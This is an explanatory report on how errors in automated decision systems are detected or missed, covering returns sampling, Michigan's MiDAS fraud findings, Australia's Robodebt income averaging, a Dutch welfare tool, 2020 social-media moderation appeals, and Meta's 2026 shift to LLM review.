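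| The customer changed their mind | Perhaps "defective", if that makes the return free | Nothing unusual | A working kettle |

Reason codes cost almost nothing and cover every return, so a sudden rise in returns marked "damaged" is a useful warning. They work badly for faults that nobody expected when writing the list. The retailer's rules can also distort them. If customers pay the postage when they change their minds but not when an item is faulty, some will report a fault that does not exist.

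AI can get more information from customers' photographs and comments than a clerk who handles one return at a time. A model can compare each photograph with the product page and group thousands of comments, which might show that nearly all the cracked kettles come from one warehouse. It cannot find a fault that appears in neither the photograph nor the comment, and customers can now fake a convincing photograph of a cracked kettle with an image generator. A camera at the returns desk avoids the problem of fake photographs by recording the actual item, but only if the item comes back.

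A retailer can find a common fault by taking back a small sample of kettles. Suppose 600 buyers report a problem and the retailer lets them all keep their kettles, saving $5 each, or $3,000 in total. Asking 30 of them, chosen at random, to return their kettles would reduce that saving by $150. If poor packing caused one in five of the problems, about six of the 30 kettles would show it, and the chance that none would is about one in 800. The sample would be much less useful for finding a fault that affected only two or three of the 600.

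Such a sample would also show how far the retailer can trust the cheaper methods. An inspector could examine the 30 kettles without seeing the reason codes or the model's verdicts, and the retailer could then compare all three. Retailers seldom publish such comparisons, and there seems to be no public estimate of how many faults they miss by refunding without a return. The risk is greatest when the same model approves the refund and records the cause. If it misreads a photograph, the retailer gets a wrong record of the fault, and a customer who already has the money is unlikely to correct it.

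## Automated fraud and debt findings in Michigan and Australia

Many of the people whom Michigan's unemployment agency accused of fraud between 2013 and 2015 learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded money from benefit recipients who often owed nothing. Many complained and tribunals ruled in their favour, but the scheme continued for years. The Michigan system and Robodebt both used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, without machine learning.

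### How MiDAS turned a wage record into a fraud finding

Michigan had practical reasons to automate. The recession of 2008 left its unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion, and state auditors found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency's new $47 million software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live on 1 October 2013. A contractor had recommended automatic decisions to "reverse the Agency culture", because employees were reluctant to make fraud findings that they thought were too harsh on claimants. The quotation appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five of the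 accused. The employees' reluctance may have let some fraud through, but it also meant that an employee had to be convinced before the agency accused anyone.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional false statement or omission. MiDAS could find signs of an overpayment but had no means of determining intent. The court describes a process that could run from start to finish without an employee:

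1. MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If a claimant had received both in the same quarter, it flagged the case as possible fraud.
2. The agency asked employers to list the claimant's earnings for each of the 13 weeks. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13 and assigned the same amount to every week.
3. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits.
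4. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. MiDAS treated silence as intentional fraud. It also found fraud if the claimant ticked "I needed the money", or said that somebody else had filed the claim or reported for them, even if they denied any intention to mislead.
5. The software issued the finding, usually at night, and demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of two to four times the amount.
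6. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the software arranged to intercept their tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

The averaging in the second step could make an honest claimant look like a fraudster. Suppose a cook earns $800 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. She correctly reports no earnings for those seven weeks. Her wages for the quarter are $4,800, or $369 a week when spread over 13 weeks, so MiDAS would show seven weeks of undeclared earnings.

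In one plaintiff's case, the agency found earnings of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. She blamed the charge on the agency averaging her earnings across those weeks, though she had admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy. The records alone could not show whether the agency had averaged her earnings, since a salaried employee might earn the same amount every week.

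### Notices that did not reach people

The questionnaire was the claimant's only chance to correct the record before the finding. People who had chosen paperless contact received an email telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, so many of the people it contacted no longer received benefits and had little reason to check. Other claimants received a letter at their last known address. The post office often returned these letters, but the agency did not mark the addresses as out of date, and MiDAS kept using them. The agency counted the lack of a reply as fraud even when the letter had been returned.

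Michelle Davison, one of the plaintiffs, had probably left her address in Flint when the agency sent a questionnaire there in October 2014. Another letter to the same address came back in November. In December she called the agency to unlock her online account and gave her new address, a homeless shelter. The agency did not send the questionnaire again, and in January it found her guilty of fraud. She said she learned of this only when she lost her federal tax refund. She won a late appeal in May 2017. Employees carried out nearly every step in her case, so having staff involved did not ensure that anyone asked her for an explanation.

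People who did receive the notices could find them hard to understand. The agency sent separate notices about the overpayment and the fraud, which had the same title and form number but often different case numbers. The fraud notice did not explain why the agency believed the claimant had acted intentionally. Neither notice mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, so a claimant who found out after 30 days might well have thought it was too late to appeal.

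Some people ignored messages they could have read. Someone opened one plaintiff's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a 2023 ruling published on FindLaw, a federal appeals court stressed that the agency had sent all four remaining plaintiffs questionnaires and notices, and that they could have appealed before losing any money. It held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the claim, without deciding whether the notices met constitutional standards. But neglecting a letter is not evidence of fraud, and MiDAS did not distinguish claimants who neglected a letter from those whose letter went to the wrong address or those who stayed silent because they were guilty.

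### What the reviews found

Claimants sued the state in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August. It then reviewed the old findings in stages.

| Review | Cases | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | Decided by the computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim count, May 2017 | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final review, August 2017 | Decided by the computer | 40,195 | 85% |
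| Final review, August 2017 | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported the first result, 93%, which became the best-known figure about MiDAS. It covers only the first group of cases, but Carr and Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* both give it as the system's error rate for the whole period. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) puts the total for the final review at 43,928 reversals, or 70% of 62,784 cases.

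The agency's categories also changed between reviews. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published in May, reported roughly 50,000 cases, about 28,000 of them with some staff involvement. By August the total had grown by more than 12,000, while the number of staff cases had fallen to 22,589. The agency must therefore have added cases and probably moved others between the groups. If all 22,427 cases from the first review were among the 40,195 in the final one, about 74% of the remaining computer decisions were wrong, which would explain the drop in the error rate from 93% to 85%.

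When the agency reversed a finding, it withdrew the accusation of fraud, but the claimant might still have been overpaid. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) states that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than the 93% suggests.

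The final error rates, 85% for automated fraud findings and 44% for those involving employees, come from different kinds of cases, so they don't show that employees halved the error rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that the staff cases had included contact with the claimant. The US Department of Labor, whose report the district court quotes, found that most automatic fraud findings in its sample came from unanswered questionnaires. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond, so an employee who applied the same rule to the same unanswered questionnaires would have done just as badly.

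Employees often applied the same rules as the software, because the agency gave them its logic trees. In the interim count, 72% of the reversals in staff cases came from averaged wages, a practice that the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Without these reversals, the reversal rate for staff cases would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%, assuming the reviewers found nothing else wrong with those cases. Most of the known errors in staff cases therefore came from a bad rule that both employees and the software applied. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could use what they had heard on the phone to override a wrong score, but a Michigan employee with a quarterly total had no independent record of what the claimant earned each week.

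To measure how much the employees contributed, the agency would have had to randomly assign similar cases to staff or software, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing which had made each decision. Employees may still have prevented many false accusations, for instance by phoning claimants who had not replied. Asking people did help, since in 15% of the interim reversals the reviewers had contacted a claimant and obtained new information.

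### What appeals in Michigan revealed

The final review was also a rare check of decisions that nobody had contested. It covered 62,784 such cases, while claimants had settled another 4,955 through appeals. The appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people contest, was about 7%. The reviewers reversed 70% of the uncontested decisions, so an agency that assumed they were correct would have been wrong about most of them.

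Few people appealed, but state auditors found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they considered, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The judges reversed, modified or dismissed the rest, or returned them to the agency. The people in those cases were not necessarily innocent, because a judge can return a case for better evidence. But the low rate was a strong reason to examine a random sample of the findings that nobody had appealed.

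Judges also identified specific faults. Government Technology, republishing a Detroit Free Press investigation, quotes an April 2014 decision in which a judge blamed a fraud finding on a "glitch" in MiDAS. The claimant had truthfully reported quitting his job, and the agency's representative conceded at the hearing that he had committed no fraud. In July another judge wrote that the software could not read information from the agency's inquiries, and in January 2015 a third found that it could not read documents scanned into a separate filing system. Anyone who had faxed a reply might have had the same problem, so the agency could have searched that filing system for unread replies.

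Automatic findings continued for more than 15 months after the April 2014 decision. The backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, which slowed the remaining warnings. The system would have looked very successful to anyone who judged it by the penalties it collected, because the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to figures from the state legislature's fiscal agency cited by MIRS News Service.

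Poor contact details also made the errors harder to correct. In October 2016, the agency sent one plaintiff a letter saying it had reconsidered her case, and the post office returned it. More than two years later, the state had refunded $20.8 million but still needed the public's help to reach roughly 500 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

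In 2022 the State of Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. The state's supreme court had limited the class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. According to Carr, a court approved the settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people.

### How income averaging created debts in Australia

Robodebt made a similar mistake with a whole year's income. Recipients of Australian benefits reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The scheme took each person's annual earnings from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year, and compared the result with these reports. If the two did not match, it could generate a debt automatically. Schneider explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that this broke social security law, which required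 the department to use a person's actual earnings in each fortnight.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and recipients may earn $150 before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. For earnings above $150, the payment due is

benefit due = $500 − 0.5 × (earnings − $150), but never less than zero

A fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims the benefit. She reports her earnings correctly and owes nothing.

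| | Each of 13 fortnights at work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefits | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 | $6,500 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | $0 | $500 | $6,500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $75 (not claimed) | $75 | $975 for the fortnights claimed |
| False debt | $0 | $425 | $5,525 |

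Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It is most misleading for people who move in and out of work, and they are also likely to need benefits for part of the year.

The same method can miss a real debt. Suppose a recipient has no other income and conceals $1,000 from one fortnight's work. The true overpayment is $425, but spreading the $1,000 over 26 fortnights gives about $38 each, which is below the $150 limit. Averaging would find no debt, and nobody would complain.

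### How checking moved from officers to recipients

The department could have resolved the fruit picker's case by obtaining her payslips. It had the power to request or compel the documents, as Schneider points out, but it usually left the recipient to disprove the debt. Recipients often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The fruit picker might have had to contact a farm that had since closed, or a manager who no longer remembered her.

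The letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, and during some periods they gave no phone number. Recipients often could not resolve the problem at a Centrelink office either. When the scheme produced more inquiries than staff could handle, the department hired temporary employees who lacked the necessary expertise. Recipients who reached a person could therefore get someone who did not understand the calculation.

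By making recipients do the checks, the department also lost much of what it might have learned from doing them itself. An officer who requested payslips for a few dozen fruit pickers would soon have noticed that their work was seasonal. If recipients could not find their payslips, the department could not see this pattern. Some recipients borrowed money or withdrew retirement savings to pay. A false debt paid by someone who couldn't disprove it would have looked the same in the department's accounts as a real one.

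Like claimants in Michigan, many Australians did not know they had a debt because they had moved, or had stopped receiving benefits and no longer checked their government inbox. Others could not reply because of illness, disability or distress. The department was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers on their files often expired. Thousands of errors could therefore have gone unreported even though the scheme caused a public outcry.

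### Tribunal rulings that did not change the scheme

People who did contest their debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed government decisions. Many of its first-level rulings rejected income averaging, Schneider reports, but the scheme stayed in place until 2019. A ruling could cancel one person's debt while the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

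If a tribunal finds that averaged income cannot prove a debt, that finding applies to every debt that depends on averaging, however unusual the person who appealed. When an agency loses a few appeals on the facts of each case, it has a reasonable argument for not redesigning its system, because people with good records are more likely to appeal and to win, so their cases may differ from the rest.

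The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations, several of them about feedback that can correct errors. It advised the departments to identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention, and to give government lawyers training that stressed the duty to give due regard to such rulings. It also recommended publishing important first-level decisions, which would help recipients and their lawyers learn that others had already won on the same point. It proposed better ways for employees who dealt with the public to give feedback, and a process for managers to review and answer it.

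Better procedures might not have been enough, because some officials did not want to know that the scheme was unlawful. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner as saying that "dishonesty and collusion" kept the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. She also found that the ombudsman, the tribunal and other watchdogs had failed to hinder the scheme.

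The commission identified the beginning of 2017 as the point when the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) quotes passages of the commission's report saying that the government chose "to double down" and attack people who complained. The opposing party was in government when the response was written and had a political interest in blaming its predecessor, but the response also cites figures that the commission had received in evidence. Officials began 220,439 reviews of recipients before 2017 and 928,751 in the later stages of the scheme, about 81% of the total. These figures count reviews, not false debts, but they show how much the scheme grew after the warnings.

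The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologised. According to the 2023 response, the scheme ended because the Federal Court found it unlawful. If that is right, the decisive feedback came from a court ruling, which the government could not avoid by settling individual cases.

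### Compensation and reform up to 2026

The first Australian class action ended in a settlement worth A$1.8 billion, but people received less than that in compensation. Schneider explains that most class members got only nominal payments, based on what they had paid towards their debts and the interest they had lost. Many others did not qualify.

A court approved a second settlement in June 2026, bringing the government's total costs to more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). By August, the company that financed the lawsuit was appealing over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). In September, parliament passed a law to protect the compensation from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).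 Without it, an income test could have counted compensation for an earlier benefits error and reduced a recipient's benefits. About 125,000 people stood to benefit from the law (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

The Australian government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted in the commission's report, some only in principle, but rejected the closing observation, which called for less secrecy about cabinet documents. It promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, more feedback from front-line staff and a replacement for the AAT. Schneider warned in 2023 that debt letters still gave little explanation and that some payments were still suspended automatically. The commissioner doubted that procedures alone could prevent another Robodebt, because much would depend on the will of the government in office.

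### Missing signals and disregarded ones

In Michigan, most of the feedback was lost at the first step in detecting errors, because many of the accused did not learn of the findings in time to contest them. A phone call before each finding, or a random audit of unanswered questionnaires, would probably have revealed the problem within months. More complaints would have made less difference in Australia, where ministers and officials had already received many. Australia needed someone with the power to stop the scheme, or at least to require a public response when tribunals repeatedly rejected its method.

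The Michigan and Australian cases differ in degree. Michigan's agency ignored judges who had explained what was wrong, and many Australians never received their letters. In both places, an appeal could correct an individual case without prompting anyone to look for others like it.

A system that leaves every decision to a person could have a similar weakness. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) examined Avola, software that helps employees of a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies legal rules to an applicant's data, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers worked with eight people from the municipality, ombudsman's offices and civil society groups to map how the system was run and supervised. They then used a method from safety engineering to work out how it could fail.

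One of the hazards they list is "failure to learn from aggregated complaints". A complaint about Avola goes to the caseworker handling the case, who may correct the decision. If nobody compares complaints across caseworkers, a faulty rule can look like a series of unrelated mistakes. The municipality would then not request a change, and the developer would not know one was needed. The software sends incident reports to the developer, but a participant from a civil society group could not tell whether these described wrong decisions or only technical faults.

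The researchers constructed this scenario and did not observe it. They also found no evidence in the municipality's impact assessment that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. But the assessment gave no error rate. It said that errors occurred but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The municipality could check this by counting the complaints that led to a changed decision and auditing a random sample of the remaining decisions.

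## YouTube, Facebook and Instagram without most of their reviewers in 2020

Few of the people accused in Michigan appealed, and most of the uncontested decisions turned out to be wrong. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic allowed a rough comparison between a company that kept its appeals open and one that largely closed them. Google, which owns YouTube, and Facebook, which owns Instagram and is now called Meta, sent home many of the people who reviewed posts and videos. All three services then relied more on classifiers, models that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals, while Facebook and Instagram often offered no appeal.

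Before the pandemic, YouTube's software usually flagged a suspicious video and a reviewer decided whether to remove it. Each quarter, reviewers find that millions of flagged videos break no rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), and their decisions help to train the software. With too few reviewers, YouTube could have removed only the videos they had time to check, which would have left more violations online. Instead, it let the software remove videos by itself, knowing that some would be harmless. For violent extremism and child safety, it also accepted lower accuracy, and removals in these areas more than tripled.

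### Appeals on YouTube

YouTube removed about twice as many videos in the second quarter of 2020 as in the first, and the share of contested decisions that it reversed also doubled.

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeal rate | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |
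| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Most of these counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the 41,000 figure comes from The Verge Today. Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million removals for the first quarter, but YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled fits the lower figure better.

Appeals to YouTube rose only in line with removals, but when reviewers checked the contested videos, they found twice as large a share of mistakes as before. Someone watching only the appeal rate would have missed this drop in accuracy.

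This doesn't mean that half of the 11.4 million removals were wrong. If the reviewers judged the appeals correctly, then

reinstated ÷ removed = (share of removals that were wrong) × (share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appealed)

The share of removed videos that YouTube reinstated on appeal doubled, from 0.7% in the first quarter to 1.4% in the second. If the owners of wrongly removed videos were as likely to appeal in both quarters, the share of removals that were wrong must also have doubled, and their number must have roughly quadrupled. The actual share is unknown because it depends on how many of these owners appealed. If 30% did, about 540,000 of the second quarter's removals were wrong, or 5%, but if only 5% did, 3.2 million were wrong, or 28%.

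Owners of removed videos may well have become less likely to appeal. YouTube stopped issuing strikes for most videos that it removed without human review. A strike stops a creator from posting for a week, and three within 90 days close the channel. Creators who lost a video but received no strike had less reason to protest, so YouTube probably received fewer reports of errors. YouTube had also announced in March that automated systems would remove some harmless videos and that appeals might take longer. The warning about mistakes may have encouraged some creators to appeal, though the warning about delays may have discouraged others. Viewers could seldom report errors on creators' behalf, since nobody had watched 42% of the removed videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*.

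The Verge Today notes that some of the reinstatements in the second quarter came from appeals made in an earlier one, but this can hardly explain the doubling. If YouTube entered April with two weeks of unanswered appeals and later granted a quarter of them, counting those reinstatements (about 6,400) in the first quarter would change the overturn rates to about 29% for the first quarter and 48% for the second.

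YouTube had expected wrongful removals, and appeals let it measure them. In September 2020 it began using more human moderators again after finding that its automated systems had removed too much borderline content, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). They returned gradually, and in April 2021 YouTube was still relying more on technology because of infections in some countries. From July to September 2022, it removed 5.6 million videos, received about 271,000 appeals and reinstated about 29,000 videos, according to Google (2022). About 11% of appeals succeeded, well below the rate before the pandemic, although nearly 5% of removals were appealed. Better software, returning reviewers and different videos could all have contributed to the fall.

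### Instagram with no appeals

Instagram reported no appeals in any category for the second quarter of 2020. EFF, a digital rights group, examined how this affected posts that Instagram removed as terrorist content. In the first quarter, Instagram removed about 440,000 such posts, received about 8,100 appeals and restored 690 posts, 500 of them after an appeal. In the second quarter, it removed almost 389,000 and restored 70.

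Removals therefore fell by 12% and restorations by 90%. At the first quarter's rate, Instagram would have restored about 610 posts in the second quarter. Restorations fell even more sharply among posts removed for child nudity or sexual exploitation, from about 16,200 to ten, while removals in that category roughly halved. The classifiers might have become more accurate, but sudden drops in two such different categories fit the closure of appeals much better.

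An unknown number of people on Instagram also noticed an error and reported it, even though the published count was zero. Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president of integrity, explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that users could still tell the company they disagreed with a decision, and that it had reviewed many of these cases. But Facebook had also told users that it probably wouldn't look at their posts a second time, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* confirms that the company left these users' objections out of its appeal figures until 2022.

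### The posts that Facebook restored without appeals

Facebook's figures for terrorist content seem to contradict the lesson from Instagram. Appeals almost disappeared there too, falling from 180,100 in the first quarter to a few hundred in the second, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2020). But Facebook restored 533,000 posts without an appeal, up from 199,200, while removals rose from 6.3 million to 8.7 million.

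Facebook had hardly any appeals in this category and lists all 533,000 posts as restored without one, so EFF was mistaken to read these figures as support for appeals. It had argued that Instagram, where users could not appeal, restored far fewer posts than Facebook, "where appeals were allowed". EFF also wrote that appeals usually lead to the vast majority of restorations, but in Facebook's terrorism category, posts restored without an appeal had outnumbered all appeals even in the first quarter.

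A company can restore so many posts without appeals because a single fault often causes many removals. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks a news photograph as terrorist propaganda. The software stores a digital fingerprint of it and removes every copy it finds, perhaps 40,000 of them. If someone later notices the mistake and deletes the fingerprint, the company can restore all 40,000 posts at once. If the company has recorded which version of a classifier removed each post, engineers can also correct a faulty version, run it again on the posts it removed and restore those that now pass.

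Meta's *Restored content* describes two ways Meta can come to restore a post it removed by mistake. One user's successful appeal can be enough to restore every copy of the post, and Meta counts the other copies as restored without an appeal. Meta may also find the error itself before the owner complains. Meta warns against treating restorations as a count of mistakes, since it also restores posts when a link that used to be malicious becomes safe.

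Facebook documented two such faults later in 2020. Between July and September, its detection software mistook harmless comments for bullying and removed them, according to Facebook's Japanese-language report for that quarter. Facebook restored 393,500 posts and comments in the category. The fault helped to raise removals from 2.4 million to 3.5 million, so a manager who judged the software by that number would have mistaken some wrongful removals for progress. In October, a similar fault led Instagram to remove many harmless posts as suicide or self-injury content. Restorations in that category rose from 48,000 to 276,500 in the last quarter of the year, according to Facebook's report on Instagram.

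Facebook did not explain the 533,000 figure when it published it. Given the size of the number and the two later cases, Facebook most likely restored the posts in bulk after somebody found a fault. But it may have restored some of them because users objected. Facebook did not count those objections as appeals, so it probably recorded these posts as restored without an appeal. The figure also can't show whether Facebook became better at finding its mistakes or made more of them.

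Bulk reversal works best when many errors have the same cause and somebody notices at least one of them. It would do little for 40,000 jokes that a classifier had each misclassified for a different reason. A shared fault can also remain for years if nobody looks at the right case. One user posted on Instagram about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Instagram removed the post and told the user that no appeal was available because of COVID-19, although it later carried one out. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case in 2021. It emerged that Facebook had misplaced guidance from 2017 that allowed such discussion. The Board feared that the loss had led to a significant number of other wrongful removals, and asked Facebook to also evaluate its automated enforcement of the policy. A classifier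 trained on decisions made without the guidance would have repeated the mistake.

For this reason, technology that applies one decision to many posts needs close checking. In 2022 the Board complained that Meta did not measure the accuracy of its image-matching banks for each policy, according to The Verge Today. More recently, Meta wrongly suspended some Facebook groups, including a bird-watching group with over a million members that its software had flagged for nudity. According to TechNave's *Meta responds to Facebook group shutdowns caused by a technical issue*, Meta blamed a technical error and promised to restore the groups, but some administrators warned others not to appeal because software was rejecting the appeals.

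Facebook may have known much more about its errors in 2020 than it published. It told the Oversight Board that it calculated separate error rates for moderators and for automation, but refused to share them, saying the Board did not reasonably need them. The Board pointed out that the number of restored posts did not provide the detail of such internal audits.

### What else changed that spring

Nobody randomly assigned the three services to keep or close their appeals, and many other things changed at the same time. YouTube deliberately made its software stricter in two areas. Lowering the threshold at which a classifier removes videos catches more violations but also more harmless videos, even if the classifier is unchanged. The higher overturn rate therefore reflects YouTube's choice of threshold as well as the absence of reviewers. It also describes the classifiers of 2020, so it is a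 poor guide to the models that Meta adopted for review in 2026.

People may have posted different things during lockdown, and the software changed too. Facebook expanded its automated detection of hate speech in several languages that spring, and removals in that category rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Even with the same rules, people appealing to YouTube would probably have more at stake than those appealing to Facebook or Instagram. A creator may have spent days on a video and earn money from it, whereas somebody whose comment disappears may not care.

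In June 2020, YouTube changed how it counts appeals, so comparisons with 2019 are unreliable. Meta later corrected Instagram's restoration figures for the first half of 2020, which had left out some comments, but said the changes were minimal in most categories.

The evidence for YouTube is fairly strong. The company predicted that it would remove more harmless videos, and its own reviewers then found such videos among the appeals. The comparison with Instagram is weaker, because closing appeals also removed most of the information about how many mistakes there were.

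### Violations that stayed online

Appeals, overturn rates and restorations all begin with a removal, so none of these figures include violations that were left up. Users can report a post that breaks the rules, but YouTube acts on reports only after a human reviews them. Reviewers can also miss violations. Gizmodo describes an experiment, published in January 2020, in which two researchers reported 300 Facebook posts that they believed broke the rules on hate speech, and moderators removed only about half.

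Facebook and Instagram probably missed more harmful posts in some categories during the spring of 2020. Facebook acted on 1.7 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the first quarter and 911,000 in the second. On Instagram, the number fell from 1.3 million to 275,000. Rosen attributed the decline to the shortage of reviewers, whom the company relied on heavily for this kind of content.

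In mid-November 2020, Facebook introduced an error into the software that recognises copies of known images, and the software began to miss content that sexually exploited children. Removals for child nudity and sexual exploitation fell from 12.4 million in the third quarter to 5.4 million in the fourth. Such a fault can be hard to notice, because the lower number could also have meant that there was less to remove. In a press call published as Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), the company said that it had found the fault and was going back to remove what it had missed. It also attributed the drop partly to widely shared material that had inflated the third quarter's total.

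Platforms can estimate how many cases they miss by checking a sample of what people see. YouTube draws a random sample of views, has reviewers judge the videos, and calculates the share of views that went to videos it should have removed. A harmful video with a small audience has little effect on this estimate. Facebook uses a similar method, but for its rarest categories it can find too few violations to estimate more than an upper limit on their share of views. In Facebook's report for the fourth quarter, that limit for child nudity and sexual exploitation was 0.05%, the same as in the quarter before the matching fault.

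These audits also depend on reviewers. YouTube could not check all of its samples in the last two weeks of March and first two weeks of April 2020, and warned that the results for that period might not be representative. Facebook published no second-quarter estimates for adult nudity or graphic violence.

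## Meta's move to AI review and AI support in 2026

In 2020 the pandemic forced Facebook and Instagram to manage without most of their reviewers. In 2026 their owner, Meta, began replacing human review by choice, with large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. In Meta's tests, these models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers. It is less clear who at Meta would learn of a mistake the tests did not cover.

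Meta had already cut back its automated removals. In January 2025 it announced steps to allow more speech, and then focused automatic detection on illegal and severe content, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. A few months later it had reduced weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A company can achieve much of that reduction by removing less content, and Social Media Today argued that users were seeing more harmful content as a result. In December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, which showed that about one removal in ten was a mistake.

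On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement "over the next few years", and that it would rely less on the outside companies that supply reviewers. It also launched an AI support assistant, which typically replies in under five seconds. On Facebook, the assistant can reset passwords, take scam reports and help users see why Meta removed a post and how to appeal.

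Meta laid off 10% of its workforce in May, according to Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*, which quotes a Reuters investigation. The company had explored shrinking some teams by up to 60% and giving their work to AI, but dropped a second round of cuts after employees revolted and productivity rose less than it had hoped. Some of the people laid off had judged accounts and handled appeals.

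In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests. Meta planned for them to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). This figure refers to tasks, although the headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies it to staff. Some employees thought there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, and outside contractors were losing their jobs, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta denied that the aim was to save money and said the models did the work better.

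### Meta's evidence

*Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes how Meta introduces AI models. Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It switches to the model only if the model consistently does better than the existing system in all tests, and afterwards it tracks accuracy and watches for unexpected changes. People still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the final decision on appeals against account disablement, Meta's term for a ban.

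In these tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 900 posts and wrongly remove 100. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87, so the wrongful share of removals would fall from 10% to about 8%. YouTube caught more violations in 2020 partly by accepting more wrongful removals, whereas Meta's models did better on both measures.

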